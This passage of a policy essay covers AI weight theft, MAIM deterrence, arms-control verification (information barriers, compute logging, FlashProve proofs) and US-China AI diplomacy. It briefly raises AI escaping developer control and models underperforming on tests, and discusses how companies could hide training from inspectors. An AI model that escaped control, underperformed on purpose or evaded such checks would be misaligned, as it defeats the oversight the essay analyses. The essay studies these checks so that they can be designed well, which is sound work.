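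The historian David Holloway, whom the essay quotes, estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which means the spies saved it two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether they saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies supplied, though he accepts that the stolen material removed a lot of uncertainty.

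In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The Soviet bomb may also have made Stalin bolder. In 1948 he refused to support a North Korean invasion of South Korea, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he believed, wrongly, that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

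The exposure in 1946 of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, may also have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. None of the race models includes this effect directly, because they treat enmity as fixed. If the discovery of a theft raises enmity, as it did in 1946, it can make a race more dangerous even when the theft narrows the gap between rivals only slightly.

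Ted Hall, one of the most important of the spies, took a different view. When he offered the Soviets his help in 1944, he wanted to prevent the United States from using a nuclear monopoly to blackmail them. In the 1990s, he suggested that a Soviet bomb might have prevented an American nuclear attack on China, though he admitted this was hypothetical. The eventual balance between two nuclear powers lasted without a nuclear war, but nobody can tell whether another two or three years of American monopoly would have ended worse.

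Evidence from the same period also suggests that hidden progress speeds up a race. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the project if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better knowledge of the German programme might have prevented some of the race, but good spying could have supplied that knowledge without giving anyone the plans for a bomb.

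*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that AI espionage would probably increase the danger, mainly because it makes rivals more hostile. It also warns that secrecy can make AI systems harder to understand, and that secrecy rules tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. The comparison with weights is imperfect, since even with stolen information the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb. Someone who stole a model's weights could use them as soon as they had enough chips, so the theft might affect a race sooner.

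### Deterrence that depends on weak security

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on the idea that rivals should be able to reach each other's AI projects. It argues that no major state would stand by while a rival gained sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state threatens to stop any rival project that makes a bid for dominance, by means ranging from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, is one activity that would call for a response.

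In their proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their weights from terrorists and disloyal insiders, but not to make their projects invulnerable to a superpower, because a state can't threaten to disable a data centre that it can't find or damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rival projects should stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and that a hidden and heavily defended race would invite panic. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals or steal their best models. If they are right, near-perfect weight security could be dangerous even when the leader in the race is careful.

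On RAND's scale, the mixture is roughly SL3 without SL4 or SL5. A company can't easily build defences that stop a well-equipped gang but not a foreign intelligence agency, and this may be getting harder, because AI is bringing the defences needed to stop criminals closer to those needed to stop states.

A rival also cannot easily tell why a company has strengthened its defences. A state might harden a data centre because it fears that terrorists will steal a model that can design pathogens, but from outside this would look much like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its projects and refuses transparency gives others good reason to suspect its intentions. Anyone who wanted the safety benefit without alarming rivals would have to explain the measures to them and offer some evidence.

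Critics also doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's reasoning model surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A state might see a rival buying chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a secret project and attack, or it might miss a breakthrough. Spies who can watch a rival's research closely can usually also steal it, so the visibility that MAIM requires would help each side catch up.

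Even a state that knew everything about a project might not be able to stop it. MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt to the most advanced AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and could go back to an earlier one. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, which probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay may not deter a state that expects to dominate the world if its project succeeds. MIRI would prefer much earlier, more easily monitored red lines, such as limits on advanced chip production or on large concentrations of computing power.

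Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without stopping a determined rival. A state that wants to press ahead would have to spend heavily on defending its projects, leaving less for research, and might choose a less dangerous way of developing AI. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for tensions that any race to superintelligence would create. That argument is fair when applied to the risk that a surprise breakthrough causes panic, but less so when applied to the advice to leave projects open to attack. Following that advice is risky even if no race develops, because a state that can break in to sabotage a model may also be able to copy it.

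Better security would gradually change how states could deter each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that leading AI projects could become very hard to sabotage, perhaps because AI systems find and repair their own security flaws. Missiles would then be the only serious threat states could make. If a state wrongly believed that a rival was training a decisive model in a certain building, it might strike and start a war between nuclear powers.

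A developer can protect its weights from theft without making its project impossible to disrupt. An isolated data centre can keep its weights from leaving while remaining visible to satellites and dependent on outside electricity, so a state that feared an imminent attempt at dominance could still interrupt the work. This seems more promising than leaving weights easy to steal, because it protects a lead that a careful developer could use to work on safety. But a worried rival could estimate the data centre's computing power only roughly from the outside, and would still need some form of inspection to learn what the chips were doing.

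## Can rivals verify an agreement without exposing what they protect?

Inspectors who learn what a rival's chips are doing may also learn how that rival builds its models. Arms negotiators have faced a similar problem for about a century. States often fail to agree on limits that would save both sides a lot of money, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could remove this fear by allowing inspections, but often refuses because the inspectors would also see things their government could use in a war.

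### The transparency-security trade-off

According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring must give the side doing it a good enough chance of catching a cheat. It must also not reveal so much else that that side would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

Their model has one state that could arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can secretly pay a cost *k* for a probability *λ* of getting a new weapon, which would be worth *G* to it. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the other side still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. In either case the cheat loses its reward for keeping the agreement. That reward can't exceed *S*, the amount the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if:

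[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. In an invented example, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. The example also assumes that monitoring with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would expose so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement.

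- If a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, a 33 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Any level of monitoring between 33 and 50 per cent allows a deal.
- If the attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, deterrence takes an 88 per cent chance of detection. Monitoring that strong exposes too much, and anything weaker invites cheating, so no deal is possible.

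Sometimes satellites and spies detect enough by themselves for the two sides to agree without inspections. If inspections exposed nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The trade-off is more severe when inspectors have to look closely or when the sites they visit hold other secrets. They have to look more closely for something small that a state can make quickly at many sites, or that resembles a civilian product. A ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium is fairly easy to check because the plants are large, slow and few, but a ban on turning the material into weapons could require visits to many military bases.

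Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept broad arms limits without them. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could monitor without permission. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Resisting inspections is therefore weak evidence of cheating. In Iraq's case, the inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

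Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that arming, because other obstacles were present too. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. But rivals can be open to a deal even when relations are poor. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that they have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

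### What would inspectors of AI need to see?

The trade-off is severe for AI. Weights and techniques take up very little physical space, and the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that inspectors have to look closely when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, and that close inspection exposes a great deal when the technology is also part of much of the economy and the armed forces.

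Data centres are the easiest part of AI to inspect. The biggest ones, like uranium plants, are few in number and slow to build. But an inspection could expose customers' data and the commercial secrets in the chips and networks, and an inspector who maps the power supply and cooling also learns how to disable the site.

If an agreement limited what models may do, inspectors would have to test the models. The inspectors could do this without copying the weights, but they would need some assurance that the company wasn't keeping a better model elsewhere.

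Training methods are the hardest to inspect without exposing secrets. Suppose an agreement banned fully automated AI research, or a design that makes a model's reasoning unreadable. To check compliance, inspectors might have to read research code and talk to the people who wrote it, and would remember what they learned.

A neutral inspectorate would reduce the danger of inspectors leaking secrets, because its staff would have no AI company of their own to help. But a rival state could still recruit a staff member or plant one. In the safest arrangement, even a dishonest inspector learns almost nothing except whether the inspected party has kept the agreement.

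### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, they have to measure it, but the measurements could reveal its design. Their partial solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed criteria and displays only a green or red light. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed one for plutonium from weapons. It could confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass without displaying the measurements.

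Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly records the measurements, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the green light. One remedy is for the two sides to make several identical devices and let the inspectors pick at random which to use and which to take apart.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without recording the secret. The host preloads each detector with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. A genuine warhead fills in the negative to give a uniform blank, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspectors choose which detector goes with which object, so the host can't prepare a false image to match a fake.

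A similar barrier for AI could be a sealed computer that puts a model through an agreed test and reports only whether the result is above or below a limit. The weights would never leave the company's building, and inspectors wouldn't see the model's answers. However, a warhead is a physical object in front of the inspectors, while a company can keep any number of copies and versions of a model. AI tests also go out of date within months, so the two sides would have to keep renegotiating the criteria. In any field, a barrier also hides suspicious signs that nobody thought to include in the criteria.

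No treaty yet relies on an information barrier to verify warheads, so nobody has tested the idea in an agreement where one side had a strong reason to cheat.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

The least intrusive check on AI is to count the chips and measure the electricity. An Nvidia H100, which many companies use to train AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days. The chips, their servers and cooling would together draw roughly 45 megawatts.

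Satellites, electricity records and sales records make a site that size hard to hide. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could also track the chips from the factory. None of this monitoring exposes anything about how a company trains its models. It does show the most computing a rival could do, which is useful to know in a negotiation.

Inspectors can't learn what the chips are for by counting them. Inside the building, they could check serial numbers and seals and look at how the chips are connected. Training a large model from scratch needs very fast links among thousands of chips, while serving customers needs much less. An agreement could therefore limit the speed of the links between groups of chips.

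That limit would be less effective against reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from attempts at tasks. Most of the computing in this stage can go to producing answers, which from outside looks much like serving customers. Visits also expose some of what companies protect. An expert inspector could learn some of what Linwei Ding stole from Google just by walking around a data centre.

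### Checking declared work

Inspectors need records to learn what the chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs, with the chip-hours, the person or account responsible, and the code, data or model involved. AI and human reviewers would then separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of the paper's illustrations, a company without limits uses 66 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable. Under a slowdown, it uses 20 per cent for that purpose and 51 per cent to serve customers.

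Published totals reveal little about methods. The auditor would see much more, because checking whether a project is in the right category requires finding out what it is for. Dean and Larsen also propose that each company publish short descriptions of a random sample of the projects it says don't improve capabilities. They admit that many cases are hard to categorize.

A company could falsify its logs, so inspectors could repeat parts of the training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a company would give the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy as training went on, along with fingerprints of the code and data. The inspectors would later choose stretches of the training at random, repeat them on hardware that both sides trust, and check that each one leads from one saved copy to the next.

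Suppose a company declares 10,000 stretches of training and has falsified 200 of them. Inspectors who repeat 150 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), using 1.5 per cent of the original computation.

The trusted hardware would have to hold the weights, the code and the data, so it would be a target for theft and need its own information barrier. It could stay in a sealed room at the company's site, with no outside connection, and report only whether each stretch matched. An exact match isn't always possible, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, and a cheat might find a way to hide something within that allowance.

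Repeating declared work does not reveal work that a company never declared. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. A company could use outside computing power or misclassify capability research. It could also hide work in customer traffic, because some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations, so the logs would not include the text.

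They think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even when companies are trying to cheat. If this means 6 per cent of total computing power, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them. At the speed assumed above, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

### What can FlashProve prove?

Cryptography may let a company prove something about its model to people who trust neither the company nor its hardware. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), such a proof is commercially useful because companies don't want to reveal weights that are at the core of their competitive advantage. It would also suit a company that keeps its weights secret for safety.

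In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that its staff built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives its purpose as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. "Inference" here means running a finished model. The process has three steps:

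1. The provider computes a commitment from the weights and publishes it. The commitment is a short fingerprint that is tied to one exact set of weights but doesn't reveal them.
2. The provider answers a request in the usual way and keeps a record. Afterwards, separate hardware repeats the whole calculation and produces a proof that the committed weights lead from that prompt to that answer.
3. The user, or an inspector, checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. This takes neither the weights nor a specialised AI chip.

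If the provider secretly used a cheaper model, or an intruder altered the answer, the provider would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passed the check. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the first step takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The proof for each 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took around 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Producing the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

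The speed depends partly on what the test counted. *17秒验明AI"真身"*, an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (孙, 2026), explains that the prototype reached 110 tokens a second by handling 24 requests together in about 223 seconds. A single request took 58 seconds, or about 18 tokens a second. The count includes the whole 1,024-token window, although each proof in the main test checked only the first token of the answer. When the team checked every token of the answers, the rate was about 39 answer tokens a second.

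Even the lower rate is a large advance. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, though on different hardware and with a different test. Part of the gain comes from the design of Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token. FlashProve has to prove only the calculation that uses those parameters and how they were selected.

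Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times the normal chip time, so no company would prove every answer, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add between 7 and 9.5 per cent to the chip time. If a company had used an undeclared model for 5,000 answers, the chance that the sample included at least one would be above 99 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). This works only if the company does not know in advance which answers the inspectors will choose, and the inspectors have a complete list to choose from.

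Inspectors could use such proofs to check that a data centre serves only approved models, or that customers receive the same model an auditor tested. The proofs might also support an agreement that let companies run existing models but not train stronger ones, since a company could prove that it ran a large amount of ordinary inference.

FlashProve can't show that no undeclared model exists. A proof establishes only that certain work happened, so a company could serve an approved model from one building, with valid proofs, and train a forbidden one in another. To rule that out, inspectors would need a complete count of the company's chips and good evidence that the declared work took up nearly all of the chips' time, neither of which the cryptography provides.

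A valid proof also does not mean that a model is safe, or that the company trained it in a permitted way. A company can produce valid proofs for a model that helps people make weapons as easily as for a harmless one. Proofs about training are much less advanced than proofs about inference, and nobody has yet shown a training proof that would be practical for a frontier model.

The prototype also hides the weights but not the architecture. That doesn't matter for Llama 4 Maverick, whose architecture is already public, but the developer of a closed model would have to reveal part of the model's design to whoever checked the proofs. The 1,024-token limit is far too low for an AI agent that works for hours. The proof comes after the answer, so it can expose tampering but not prevent it.

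The software might contain mistakes. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match exactly. A rival state would want its own experts to compare them before relying on the system. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress".

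### Why do faster algorithms call for closer inspection?

Any agreement that counts chips assumes that computing power is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and that assumption is getting weaker. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

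A treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's models that year. A lower limit wouldn't stay low enough for long. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a model that takes 32,000 chips today will take about 4,000 in two years. Those chips would draw less than 6 megawatts, so they would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

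Faster progress also makes secret work more likely to succeed before anyone notices. In the invented example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, doubling that chance made a deal impossible.

Computing power still matters, and Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a count of a company's chips is a better guide to how much research it can do than to how capable its next model will be. That is one reason to ask how a company divides its computing power, as Dean and Larsen do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting that division, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee the company's agents. Outside evaluators based inside the company would monitor the figures.

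In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. No company would cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a count of chips, loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power.

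Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could keep its loss above the limit and still make its models much more capable. Companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

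Inspectors could compare models' losses by testing every model on the same text, kept secret until the test so that nobody could train on it. An information barrier could report only whether a model's loss was above the limit. Inspectors would still need access to the raw model from the first stage of training, which companies don't normally share, and some assurance that the company had no better model.

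Each improvement in the measurement brings inspectors closer to something that companies want to hide.

| What inspectors examine | How well it tracks capability | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and electricity use | Poorly, and less well as algorithms improve | The size and location of data centres |
| Division of computing power | Fairly well for the pace of research, but not for any one model | Research priorities and the size of projects |
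| Pretraining loss | Well for the first stage of training only | How good the company's data and methods are |
| Tests of the finished model | Well, if it is the company's best model and doesn't underperform | What the model can do, including dangerous skills |
| Research code and experiments | Well, for someone with time to understand them | The methods themselves |

Companies can sometimes disclose what they used to keep secret, as they did with loss curves. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) says leading companies had long counted these curves among their most sensitive information, because they reflect the quality of a company's data, architecture and algorithms. Less than two weeks after OpenAI published its curve, Anthropic published its own, including three unreleased models. In early November, however, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative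 about the speed of its research. One company's disclosure can make another more willing to follow, since neither then gives up an advantage alone. But a curve shows rivals how fast a company is improving, not how to match it, so it was probably one of the easier secrets to share.

### Where do theft prevention and inspection agree?

Inspections can increase the risk of theft, but several security measures also make inspections more reliable. The clearest example is a log that nobody can secretly change. A security team uses it to find out who opened or copied the weights, and an inspector uses it to find out which jobs ran on which chips. The log has to resist tampering by someone with high-level access, whether a thief or a manager who wants to hide a forbidden training run.

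Inspections are also easier when the weights exist in only a few guarded places. Limits on outgoing data make a model harder to steal and harder to copy to an undeclared site. Requiring two people to approve any access creates a record and a second witness. Seals and serial numbers on chips let both the company and the inspectors notice when one goes missing.

Limiting the use of a dangerous model also does little good if outsiders can steal the weights. Suppose two states agree not to deploy a model that can design pathogens, and to keep it in sealed facilities. Even if both keep their word, criminals or a third state could copy the weights, and the agreement wouldn't bind them. Each party therefore has reason to care about the other's security, and might want the agreement to set a minimum level of protection. Inspectors could check that level too, though a list of a site's defences would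 be useful to an attacker. They could limit what they learn by testing a few measures at random and reporting only whether the site passed.

Security measures help inspectors less when they are designed to hide activity from everyone. If a company strictly compartmentalizes its work, there may be no single employee who can explain to an inspector what a whole cluster is doing. A company that encrypts or deletes records to protect them from thieves might also leave inspectors with nothing to check. Keeping the records in sealed storage that opens only when the company and the inspectorate both agree would largely protect them from theft while preserving them for inspection.

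Features that allow inspection are cheapest to build into a secure data centre before it opens. A sealed room for repeating training work, chips that sign their own records and separate meters for each cluster are all harder to add once the site is running and holds secrets. The highest security levels will take years to reach, so companies and governments planning such sites now could include these features before any agreement exists. They would lose little if no agreement followed, because most of the same equipment would help them catch a thief.

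## Does presenting security as a way to win make cooperation harder?

Features that let inspectors check a secure data centre are useful only if governments want inspections. Whether they do may depend partly on why they protect their models. A government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone has a reason to let a rival check its precautions, but one trying to beat that rival has a reason to reveal as little as possible.

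### Security as national victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay Situational Awareness is the best-known argument for security as a way to win. He called American algorithmic insights "the secrets that will determine the future of the free world" and wanted the country to guard them like the blueprints of its newest bombers and submarines. He also gave safety reasons, including the need to contain an AI that escapes its developers' control, but he thought victory and safety both depended on a lead over China.

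Aschenbrenner's main historical example is from 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and had no American result to check against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this mistake doomed the German bomb. Some historians doubt that it was decisive, because the German army also considered sufficiently pure graphite too expensive. The example shows how secrecy can hinder a rival, but nobody was trying to negotiate nuclear limits with Nazi Germany, so it doesn't show how secrecy might do harm when rivals need an agreement.

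In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that the government should do much of the work of protecting AI models. He compares AI companies to private nuclear facilities and warns that China could gain a "strategic monopoly on global power" if it developed very advanced AI first. For the riskiest models, he proposes government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that would make the models and the methods behind them state secrets. Intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety tests, though the state would still enforce secrecy about their weights and new algorithms. Arnold has also written books about the harms of government secrecy.

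Two researchers from the same Georgetown University centre testified about Chinese theft in April 2026. Helen Toner told a Senate hearing entitled "Stealth Stealing" that protecting AI secrets was as important to American competitiveness as rapid innovation, but that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

Andrew Lohn, who appeared before a commission that advises Congress on China, questioned whether the United States and China are in the same race. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) says American companies are trying to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China is trying to maximise its reach with free models that are good enough for many uses. China blocks American AI services, and by late April it had not bought any of the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it. Lohn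 calls it a mistake to assume that Chinese leaders share the American fixation on having the most capable AI.

If he is right, better weight security can't win the race China is running. Chinese companies could still take customers from American ones with cheaper models that anyone can download. A limit on the most advanced models might also hurt China less than Americans expect, which would make it easier to negotiate. But a country's aims can change as it catches up. Lohn estimated that Chinese models were only about half a year behind American ones, and DeepSeek says its goal is artificial general intelligence.

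Critics of the victory argument claim that it makes rivals more hostile, that it justifies secrecy that blocks inspection, and that it makes a government unwilling to negotiate. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

### Does talk of a race make rivals more hostile?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. It can make other countries feel threatened, discourage discussion between them and encourage developers to neglect safety, which could then start the race it describes. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

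In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first, and warned that belief in such an attempt was leading Americans to reject regulation and cooperation. In an earlier paper, he and colleagues from Britain and China blamed some of the mistrust between the countries on misunderstanding, and argued that countries can cooperate on practical problems without first agreeing on values.

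This is a plausible account of how hostility could grow, but it is difficult to test. Besides talking about winning, American officials restrict chip exports, threaten sanctions and accuse companies of theft. Chinese officials react to all of this together, and nobody has isolated the effect of the talk about winning.

Even a modest rise in enmity between competitors could reduce safety. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a campaign for better security raised enmity to 0.9 and left the lead unchanged, the safety level would fall to 0.33. The campaign would have to widen the lead to 0.45 to restore the original safety level.

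### Does it justify secrecy that blocks inspection?

Arnold's classification system would affect inspection most directly. If training methods became state secrets, a company could commit a crime by showing them to a foreign inspector, or even to an American auditor without a clearance. Governments could write exceptions into the law, but they would have to do so before carrying out an agreement.

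However, inspection and security conflict whatever reason a government gives for its secrecy. Even a government concerned only with safety would refuse to show inspectors how a model designs pathogens. A government that wants security in order to win would also keep harmless information secret if a rival might find it useful, such as how quickly a company's research is advancing or what is holding it back. Inspectors would need some of this information to verify a slowdown.

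Toner's testimony shows that someone can worry about Chinese theft and still favour disclosure. She suggests on-site audits under a confidentiality agreement and points out that spies can already try to steal the same material from the company.

Secrecy can give a rival a reason to steal a model. Lohn notes that Anthropic did not make its Mythos model generally available, so a Chinese agency that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it. Sharing some test results could reduce that incentive, although impressive results might also make the model a more tempting target.

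### Does it stop governments from negotiating?

The dispute over distillation tests this claim fairly well, because American officials accused China of copying AI while the two governments were discussing AI risks. The governments had agreed to start talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said many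 American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

In a joint public advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the six.

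China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day as "unfounded accusations or smears", but in the same statement called for closer cooperation on AI. The commerce ministry was more hostile. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson accused Washington of technological hegemony and double standards. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

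The talks continued despite the advisory. On 20 September, 12 days after it, the two sides discussed AI at trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two results and said the next round of the dialogue was due in November.

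The United States also combined competition with diplomacy in November. On the 16th, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Three days later, Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He also says that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement.

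These events show that a government can talk about winning and still negotiate. Trump had called beating China the main thing that matters in AI, yet his government reached three agreements with China in two months (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

But none of the agreements limits what either country may build or gives inspectors access to anything, and neither side could easily check what the other's armed forces do with AI in a crisis. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. So the desire to win may limit how much a government offers, even if it doesn't prevent negotiations.

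Trump's reported objection to stricter rules is weak evidence even for that narrower claim. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A president with no foreign rival might raise the same concern about innovation. Xi also had something to gain from sounding cooperative, since China is behind and would lose less from limits on frontier AI.

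American officials made their complaint harder to settle by presenting distillation mainly as theft, because an agreement would then require China to restrict a practice that its government encourages. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that Beijing was promoting distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Chinese researchers have also published their methods. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba.

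The United States could complain on safety grounds that distilled models may lack the original's protections against misuse. China could respond by requiring companies to test distilled models and add safeguards, without admitting theft or giving up the technique. That would not satisfy an American official who mainly wants to preserve the US lead. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor. If they are right, the United States could accept safeguards on distilled models and give up less of its lead than Washington fears.

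### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to combine secrecy with international control once before, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could produce a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and would inspect all countries. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

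The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out the controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

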